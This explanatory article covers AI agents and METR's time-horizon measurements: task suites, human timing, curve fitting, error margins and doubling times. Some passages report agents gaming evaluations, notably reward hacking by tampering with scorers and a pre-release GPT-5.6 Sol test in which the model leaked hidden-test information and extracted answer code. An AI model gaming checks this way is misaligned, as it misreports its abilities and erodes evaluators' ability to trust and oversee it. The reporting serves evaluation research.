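# What AI agents can do in coding, research and office work, and how fast the length of their tasks is growing

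## What an AI agent is and what is meant by the length of a task

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, such as a terminal, a web browser or a folder of files, so that it can carry out jobs with many steps. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in response to text. On its own it can describe how to repair faulty software, but when working in a loop with a terminal it can also open the code, change it, run it, read the error message and change it again.

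The best-known measure of agents' progress is the length of the tasks they can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to agents. It then calculates each agent's time horizon, which is the task length, measured in skilled human working time, at which it predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take skilled people two hours, though readers often mistake it for how long the agent can work alone.

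### The agent loop

Companies use the word "agent" loosely. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* reserves it for systems where the model controls the order of steps and the use of tools, and calls a system a "workflow" if a programmer set the path beforehand. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent more briefly as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the loop in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, through a small example. A user wants an architecture diagram in README.md, the file that introduces a software project.

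1. The software around the model assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model will read. It holds standing instructions, a list of the available tools, the folders in which the agent may write, the current folder and, at the end, the user's one-line request.
2. The model generates output. This is either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, and here it is a request to run the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file.
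3. The surrounding software runs the command, since the model can only produce text.
4. The software adds the printed file to the end of the prompt.
5. The model processes the longer prompt and generates its next output, for instance a command that writes the diagram into the file. The cycle of output, tool call and result repeats as often as the job requires.
6. The loop stops when the model produces a message with no tool call in it, in this case a note that the diagram is in place.

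In Bolin's example, the user then replies that the diagram lacks a bike shed. The next prompt includes this reply and everything before it, and the loop starts again.

The growing prompt is the agent's working memory, and its size is limited by the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens (short pieces of text) that the model can read and write in total in one call. A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls, enough to fill the window. When the history passes a certain size, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items representing it, a process called compaction. On a long job, the agent may therefore be working from a condensed version of its earlier steps.

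### Scaffold, budget, subagents and interventions

The software around the model is called the scaffold, or, in Bolin's term, the harness. It supplies the tools, returns their results to the model, and manages memory and budget. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, defines an agent as a model plus a scaffold. The scaffold affects how well the agent performs. For example, Anthropic's engineers found that their coding agent made mistakes with file locations after it had moved out of the project's main folder. They changed the tool to always require the full path, and the mistakes stopped without any change to the model.

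METR could measure the scaffold's effect when it moved its tests from one software system to another. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes on the old system and 78 minutes on the new one, with the same tasks. Two of the five models compared did significantly better on the old system, and METR attributed this to the scaffold. The differences were small compared with the margins of error, but a score is still a measurement of a particular model in a particular scaffold.

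A token budget limits how much text the model may process on one job. METR sets token and time limits for each run, then checks whether the model had enough tokens, because a run can fail when a larger budget would have let it succeed. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), those models cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. An agent's input includes the history that the scaffold resends at every step.

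An agent can start other agents, called subagents, to do parts of its job. In the arrangement Anthropic describes, a central model splits the task, gives the parts to worker models and combines their results. This suits jobs whose parts cannot be known in advance, such as a change to a program that turns out to require edits to many files.

An intervention is a human correction or instruction during the job. The remark about the bike shed is one, since the user did not yet regard the job as done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how its own researchers use agents, found at least one intervention in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. METR's test tasks involve no exchange with a person, so "the agent succeeded" means something rather different in the two settings. Fewer interventions also do not necessarily save a proportionate amount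 of labour. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) points out that an agent needing half as many corrections will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each correction will take a person longer.

### Human time, run time, difficulty and worth

When METR describes a task as two hours long, it means a skilled person who is new to the material needs about two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the people who are timed to new hires or freelance contractors. Someone who already knew the project would often be faster. All the horizons in METR's data use this measure.

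An agent's running time is a separate measure from the length of its task. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and need to look up less. Large running-time figures can instead overstate how much work was done. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays (of eight running hours each) for each workday of human labour. This does not imply that agents did three times as much work as the staff, because some of those hours went into failed attempts and an hour of running time has no fixed value in human hours. Similarly, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 helped to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours, which is the elapsed time, not the time mathematicians would have needed.

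Experiments in which people work with agents need another measure of time. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of "active human time", meaning their own working hours, to speed up a program with an agent's help.

The time horizon is meant to capture difficulty, using the time a task takes people as a stand-in. This works on average but fails for many individual tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

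Difficulty for AI systems also rises unevenly with human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AI systems. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The relation between human time and difficulty also differs greatly between kinds of work. METR's January note puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, while its horizon on software was around two hours.

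The length of a task is also different from the value of its result. SWE-Lancer is a set of paid freelance software jobs that OpenAI turned into a test. METR's note reports that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, even though one would expect better-paid jobs to be longer and so harder for a model. The note's author still does not know why. Short tasks can also matter a great deal. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that most emails take less than an hour to write, yet writing them is still an important part of billions of people's days. It thinks people still do such short tasks partly because tasks come bundled together, which makes it awkward to hand over just one, and partly because the work needs to be reliable. An agent that succeeds half the time is of little use where mistakes are serious and hard to spot.

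Work counts as one long task only to the extent that each step depends on the ones before it. METR gives the example of 1,000 mathematics problems that each take a person an hour. Solving them all is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people, or 1,000 copies of a model, could each take one. Searching ten million words for a particular sentence is not a long task in this sense either. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. The January note therefore defines the horizon as the amount of *serial* human labour that an agent can replace. By this definition, ten thousand agents working side by side do not necessarily complete a long task, even though their total run time is enormous.

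### Three kinds of evidence

Most of the long-run data come from automatically scored tests. A program checks the answer, for example by running the agent's code against a set of tests, so researchers can easily repeat the tasks and compare models released years apart. METR makes six attempts at each task. But the tasks have to be self-contained and precisely specified, unlike most jobs. They also resemble the exercises that companies use in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and the training process adjusts it towards the behaviour that scored well. Any task a computer can grade can become such an exercise, and METR concedes in its note that this makes it hard to build a gradable test that does not overstate performance on real work.

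When a task has no answer key, researchers ask experts to judge the result. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, included such tasks, one of which was to design a new test of AI ability. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Expert judgement is slow and expensive, and experts can disagree, so these studies tend to be small. But it can assess skills that automatic scoring misses, such as recognising which questions are worth answering.

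Records of real use come from the logs of people doing their jobs. OpenAI's September report used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had done what researchers asked, and sorted the requests by an estimate of how long a person would have taken. OpenAI published a newer edition in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents in that edition finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. These tasks include the messy details of real work, but nobody timed a person doing them, the classifier can be wrong, and the mix of tasks changes as researchers learn what to delegate.

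The choice between these kinds of evidence can change the answer by more than a factor of ten. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success and finds that the test-based figures are 33 times those in OpenAI's internal records and 41 times those in Google's. Naam estimated the test-based figures from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI calculates from many tests, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But the gap is too large for a test horizon to be read as a description of what agents do at work.

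### The models

As of December 2026, the leading models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone. Organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

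Much of the evidence concerns older models, which the table places in order.

| Released | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | | GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 | |
| 2023 | | GPT-4 | |
| 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4o, o1-preview | |
| First half of 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 | o3 | |
| Second half of 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
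| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | |
| Later in 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, then Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 |

OpenAI uses "Codex" both for its family of coding agents, including their scaffold, and in the names of models such as GPT-5.3-Codex.

Time-horizon measurements lag behind model releases. A round of METR's tests takes at least one to two weeks, publication is often delayed further, and METR skips some models. As of its May 2026 update, METR's time-horizon page had no figure for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and its newest entry was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

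## How the length of task an agent can complete is measured

To calculate a time horizon, METR collects tasks, times people doing them, runs an agent on each task several times and fits a curve to the results. Most of the uncertainty comes from collecting the tasks and timing people.

### The tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes the first suite, which had 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems, each with a fixed length of eight hours. METR wrote the other 66, called "software atomic actions" (SWAA), which are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds. METR included them so that models from before 2023 could pass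 some of the tasks.

Five examples from the paper give an idea of the range.

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples |
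| 8 hours | Make a program that tests trading strategies run up to 30 times faster by writing code for graphics chips |

Some tasks are close variants of each other, so METR groups tasks into families and weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts four times as much as a single unrelated task, instead of 16 times.

In January 2026 METR revised the suite. It added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and changed the description, the human time or both for another 53. Most of the removals and changes dealt with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring, or tasks an agent could easily pass without doing the work.

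| | March 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 66 |
| HCAST | 97 | 157 |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 5 |
| **All tasks** | **170** | **228** |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, timed with people | 6 | 5 |

The number of long tasks in the suite more than doubled, but the number that had been timed fell by one. The lengths of the other 26 long tasks are estimates.

The revision also changed the scores of models that had themselves stayed the same. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes these shifts mainly to the new mix of tasks and to chance variation between runs. Horizons are therefore comparable only if they were measured on the same suite. Kinniment and colleagues changed the mix again in November 2026, adding tasks that Newsroom America describes as far longer and more open-ended.

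### Timing people

METR times professionals, called baseliners, who have about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. They made over 800 attempts at tasks in the first suite, which took 2,529 hours in total. About half of the attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded (286 of 558).

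METR calculates one time per task by taking the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts, which means multiplying the *n* times together and taking the *n*th root. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. One very slow person affects the geometric mean less. METR estimates that using ordinary averages would make its task lengths about 25% longer.

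METR leaves people's failed attempts out of its estimates of task length because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. But if someone works for six hours without finishing, that is some evidence that the task takes more than six hours. Counting failures this way would raise METR's estimates of both task lengths and agents' horizons.

People can always improve their solution to a RE-Bench task, so METR fixes the task length at eight hours. An agent passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

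Some tasks have no usable human time because nobody attempted them or too few people succeeded. A researcher then estimates the time, sometimes with an expert's help. These estimates cover 21 tasks in the first suite and, according to Fithian, 29% of the current one. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) compared estimates with real timings for tasks that had both. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Single timed attempts were not much better, with about 80% within a factor of three, but averaging several reduces the error.

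A task estimated at eight hours could quite easily take three. One person who wrote a task for HCAST complains in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that METR's data list the easy version of that task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

A task's measured length also depends heavily on who is timed doing it. In a small experiment with real changes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. Agents succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would.

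### Running the agents and checking for cheating

METR's staff first try a new model on a small practice set to choose a scaffold and fix failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability. Then they run the agent on the main set, with several independent attempts at each task (eight in the original paper, six now), or about 1,000 runs in all. METR counts each attempt as a success or a failure. If the scoring program gives a graded score, METR turns it into a pass or fail using the target the human baseliners had to reach.

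Agents sometimes pass a task without doing it, for instance by tampering with the program that scores it. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR searches the runs for it using language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the score.

A model might also have seen the tasks during training. About 15% of the suite is public, and developers are asked not to train on it. When METR recalculated using only private tasks, most models' 50% horizons moved by no more than 5–10%. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception. Its horizon dropped by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

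Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench. On four of its problems, the earlier Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also particularly good at optimisation problems like these, so METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate. Even so, a handful of tasks accounted for almost five hours of the model's horizon.

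shash42 (2025), in *how to game the metr plot*, made a related criticism of the first suite. It had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models' horizons then lay, and their topics were public. A company that trained its model on similar work could raise the model's horizon, perhaps without intending to.

### From successes and failures to a time horizon

On METR's tasks, agents' success rates fall by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the time a task takes humans. The method depends on this pattern, which does not hold for all kinds of tasks. Fithian points out that METR found only a weak relation between human time and success on tasks about understanding videos, and the same is true of some freelance work.

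For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

- **P(t)** is the predicted probability that the agent succeeds at a task of length *t*.
- **t** is the time the task takes skilled people.
- **h** is the agent's 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the part in brackets after β is zero and P is exactly one half.
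- **β** is the slope. A large β means that success falls off sharply as tasks get longer.
- **log₂** is the logarithm to base 2, so log₂ h − log₂ t is the number of doublings between the task's length and the horizon.
- **exp** is the exponential function, e raised to the power in brackets.

A computer finds the values of *h* and β that make the agent's actual pattern of successes and failures most probable. With those two numbers, METR can calculate the horizon at any success rate *p*:

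t = h × 2^(−ln(p/(1−p))/β)

For example, Claude Opus 4.6, whose result METR has examined closely, has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes, based on METR's statement that a correction would raise it by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes.

The 50% horizon is 10.3 times the 80% horizon, or 3.36 doublings. At 80% success the odds are four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, so β is 1.386 divided by 3.36, or about 0.41. Each doubling of a task's length therefore cuts the odds of success by about a third. On this curve, Opus 4.6 has a 60% chance of completing a six-hour task, 50% at 12 hours, 40% at 24 hours and 33% at 40 hours.

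The results look odd for shorter tasks. Reaching 99% success, or odds of 99 to one, takes about 11 halvings from 12 hours, which gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. Taken literally, this means that an agent that completes a third of week-long tasks would be less than 99% reliable on tasks that take a person half a minute.

### A constant failure rate

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simpler curve that gives very different answers at both ends. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that the task would take a person. Forethought's web version of the essay compares this to radioactive decay, where an atom has the same chance of decaying at any moment. One reason to expect this pattern is that a long task is a chain of steps, and a mistake at any of them can end the attempt.

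The formula has a single parameter:

P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here *h* is both the 50% horizon and the half-life. The chance of success is a half at *h*, a quarter at twice *h* and an eighth at three times *h*. An agent with a half-life of 12 hours has about a 0.1% chance of failing in each minute of human time. It would succeed at only about 10% of 40-hour tasks, but its 99% horizon would be about 10 minutes, about 30 times longer than on METR's curve.

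The 80% horizons are a reasonable test of the two. If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6, that would be 3 hours 50 minutes, but METR's estimate is 1 hour 10 minutes. The original paper also found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

Ord has since dropped the constant failure rate, and concludes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. Agents therefore do better on tasks beyond their 50% horizon than the constant rate implies, and worse on shorter ones. The logistic curve is also above the constant-rate curve for the longer tasks and below it for the shorter ones.

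A Weibull curve, which statisticians use to study survival times, can represent a falling failure rate. It replaces *t/h* in Ord's formula with (*t/h*)^k, and the rate falls when *k* is below 1. METR compared this curve with its own and several others by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest, and checking how well it predicted the missing results. The Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve did about equally well. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all the agents predicted best, probably because there are too few tasks to estimate a slope for each agent.

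Fithian also found that the shared slope was more accurate than METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures. The predictions improved further when the curve could bend, so that difficulty did not have to rise by the same amount with each doubling of human time.

The table shows what each curve implies for Opus 4.6. The first two columns are METR's estimates or are calculated from its percentages, except in the last row, where the constant-rate curve starts from METR's 50% horizon. The other columns are calculated from the formulas.

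| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Success at 40 hours | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope for each agent | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 33% | 20 seconds |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 36 min | 21% | 2 minutes |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 8 min | 27% | 8 seconds |
| Constant failure rate | 12 h | 3 h 50 min | 10% | 10 minutes |

The first three curves predict the test results about equally well, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 15, so the 99% figure mostly reflects the choice of curve. METR estimates that measuring it properly would take about 300 highly varied, almost fault-free tasks in each band of task length. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon would be zero.

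The 40-hour column is doubtful for a simpler reason, which is that no task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours.

The easy tasks can even distort the middle of the curve. On a logistic curve, the chance of failing a very short task is close to zero, but agents do occasionally fail such tasks, which makes the fitted curve flatter. METR tested this effect by treating Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline number, fell from 12 hours to nine even though the results were strictly better.

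The 80% horizon comes from the same two parameters as the 50% horizon, so it is not a separate measurement of reliability. An agent that improves only on very hard tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. Under some of the curves METR considers reasonable, the 80% horizons of recent models are up to twice as long as the published ones. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the published 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude.

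Until March 3, 2026, METR's curve fitting also mistakenly included a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat. Correcting this lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

### Why the margins of error widen near the top

METR calculates its margins of error by bootstrapping. It draws a new set of results at random from the existing ones, choosing first among the task families, then among the tasks in each family, and then among the attempts at each task. A draw can include the same item more than once and leave others out. METR then fits the curve again and repeats the whole procedure thousands of times. The confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. It shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks are in the suite, but not how much it depends on errors in the human times or on the choice of curve.

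The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and its upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths of more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Understanding AI, a newsletter, points out that METR needs both tasks an agent can do and tasks it can't in order to locate the agent's limit. Only a few tasks in the suite still defeated Opus 4.6, and when the random draw leaves out several of them, the curve can cross 50% at a very long task length.

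METR's David Rein said of the result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR now warns on its time-horizon page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite.

Adding long tasks makes the estimate less uncertain. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimated horizon under the first suite and 2.3 times after the January revision. Running the same tasks more often helps much less, because agents tend to repeat their results. Fithian found that in 83% of cases an agent either passed every attempt at a task or failed every one. If the attempts were independent, this would happen in about 60% of cases.

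Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the estimate of any single model's time horizon, because a suite with unusually easy two-hour tasks would raise every model's score. Even so, METR sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

### How much errors in the human times matter

The confidence intervals treat each task's human time as exact, which it isn't. The tasks with the longest listed times probably take somewhat less time than listed, because a task is more likely to be among the longest if its time was overestimated. This exaggerates the 50% horizons of the best models.

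METR tried two ways of estimating the size of the effect. It first capped all task lengths at eight hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by only 10–15%. It also added more random error to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to a case with no error. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR warns against relying on that number and says the right correction could be anywhere from zero to a 60% cut.

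In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the analysis to the doubling time (the calendar time the best horizon takes to double). The reanalysis, dated November 29, covers failed attempts, tasks with only a few timings and tasks where METR had to estimate the time.

The horizons were fairly sensitive to how human times were estimated. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Opus 4.6, that would mean a horizon anywhere from about five to 28 hours, not counting uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Random error in the human times mattered less, widening the confidence intervals by 14%.

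The doubling time, by contrast, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that makes all tasks look twice as long also doubles every model's horizon, which leaves the time between doublings unchanged.

An error that grows with the length of the task would distort the measured growth rate, and ErnestScribbler describes one that the available data cannot rule out. If stronger baseliners worked on the harder tasks, their times would make those tasks look too short compared with the easy ones. The horizons of the best models would then be too low, and growth would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

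METR's Tom Cunningham has raised a similar concern about the longer tasks, most of which nobody has timed. If the estimates of their length are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

METR does not expect such errors to change the long-run doubling time much, because the tasks in its suite differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000. That is about 13 doublings, and a threefold error at the long end would add or remove only about one and a half of them. One or two years contain far fewer doublings, so the same error would matter much more over that time.

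## How fast the measured task length has grown

The best agents' 50% time horizon rose from about two seconds in 2019 to about 12 hours in February 2026. It doubled roughly every seven months over most of that period and about every four months from early 2025. By spring 2026, METR's tasks were too easy to measure the leading models well, so figures for the newest models are much rougher.

### The measured horizons

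The table gives METR's figures for a series of leading models, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The GPT-2 figure comes secondhand from a short summary, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

| Model | Released | First suite | Revised suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 min (2.5 to 10) | 3.5 min (1.6 to 7) |
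| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min (28 to 94) | 60 min (32 to 106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.6 h (0.8 to 2.8) | 2.0 h (1.2 to 3.4) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 h (1.1 to 4.7) | 3.6 h (2.0 to 8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 h (1.8 to 21) | 5.3 h (2.8 to 12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | 12 h (5.3 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Spring 2026 | | at least 16 h (8.5 to 55) |

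Only the last two rows include the March 2026 correction to METR's curve fitting.

METR remeasured 14 of its 33 models on the revised suite. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some had been far behind the best models when they came out. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to the scaffold. The early part of the series therefore uses only results from the first suite.

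### Why METR stops at 16 hours

METR added the early version of Mythos Preview to its time-horizon page on May 8, 2026, the same date as the warning about measurements above 16 hours. For this model, METR gave a lower bound instead of an exact figure. As with Opus 4.6, too few tasks in the suite were hard enough to show where the model's limit lies. The interval for Mythos Preview falls entirely inside the one for Opus 4.6, so these tests can't show how far apart the two models are. A month earlier, Lee (2026) had warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

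Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. To get three successful timings of a 40-hour task, METR would need about six attempts, or up to 240 hours of paid work, because only about half of its baseliners' attempts at the longer tasks in the first suite succeeded. Ten such tasks would take almost as many hours as all the timing for the first suite. A comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the existing, incomplete set of human timings took several researcher-years of work. It also notes that most jobs of more than 16 hours are not fully self-contained, so a self-contained test of that length is likely to be less realistic than a short one.

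Cheating is another problem. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, the model included exploits in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

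The horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts. This is a bigger problem for strong models, since rescoring a few runs can change their horizons a lot. METR's account of this evaluation also needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before publication.

### The November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues used the longer and more open-ended tasks in METR's November 20 update. Its title ends with the observation that the relevant abilities "are getting harder to measure".

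*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week (roughly 40 hours of skilled labour). It also reports that the length of task the best models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. The work-week figure is second-hand, and Faisal gives neither a success rate nor a margin of error for it.

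The 40-hour figure fits the earlier series. If agents' horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 would grow to about 40 hours by August. The match is only approximate, because the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, according to Faisal. If the estimates were double the true times for very long jobs but not for shorter ones, the "work week" would really be two and a half days, and growth would look faster than it was.

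### Doubling times

METR calculates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the best models' horizons, plotted against their release dates. The result depends on which years the line covers and which suite the horizons come from. This table gives METR's January 2026 results and the yearly growth each implies.

| Models released | First suite | Growth per year | Revised suite | Growth per year |
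|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 3.6-fold | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 4.6-fold | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold | 89 days | 17-fold |

The 197-day figure uses horizons from the first suite for models from before 2023, because METR has no others for them. METR rounds 196 days to seven months, though it is closer to six and a half. The November update gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which means tenfold growth a year. That is slower growth than the 89-day doubling time METR had reported in January.

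The original chart showed task length doubling every seven months. Press reports on the update, including those by Newsroom America and Faisal, incorrectly give this figure as four months, which is close to the revised suite's result for models since 2023.

METR also finds very similar trends for 50% and 80% horizons, though the two are not independent measurements.

### Did growth speed up in 2024?

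METR's original report mentioned that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post about the January revision, describes that estimate as speculative because it rested on only six data points, and treats the revision as confirmation. This slightly overstates the evidence, because 155 of the revised suite's 228 tasks come from the first suite, so the revision isn't a fresh test.

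The revision also lowered older models' horizons and raised those of recent ones, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

The new tasks can't fully explain the speed-up, because it also appears on the original suite. On that suite, the fit for all models gives 1.9 doublings a year, and the fit for models since 2024 gives 3.4. On the revised suite, the fit for models since 2024 gives 4.1. By this count, about two-thirds of the apparent speed-up was visible on the original suite, and about a third came from changing the tasks.

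The estimated doubling time also depends on the starting date. The next table shows the average doubling time between pairs of models, calculated from METR's horizons. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about nine minutes on the first suite and about six minutes on the revised tasks.

| From one model to the next | Time between releases | Doubling time, first suite | Doubling time, revised suite |
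|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 49 months | 6.7 months | |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 14 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9 months | 3.6 months | 2.8 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 months | 3.8 months | 3.7 months |

These numbers are rough because each depends on only two models, and GPT-4o's interval on the first suite runs from four to 18 minutes. Still, growth appears to have been slow for about a year after GPT-4 and then very fast. A trend line that starts in 2024 leaves out most of the slow period, so it is steeper than one that includes all of it.

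The rise in time horizon from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet also looks more impressive than it was. Most of it falls between 2 and 30 minutes, and Fithian found that longer tasks in this range are hardly any harder for AI systems. A modest improvement in ability could therefore produce a large jump in the horizon.

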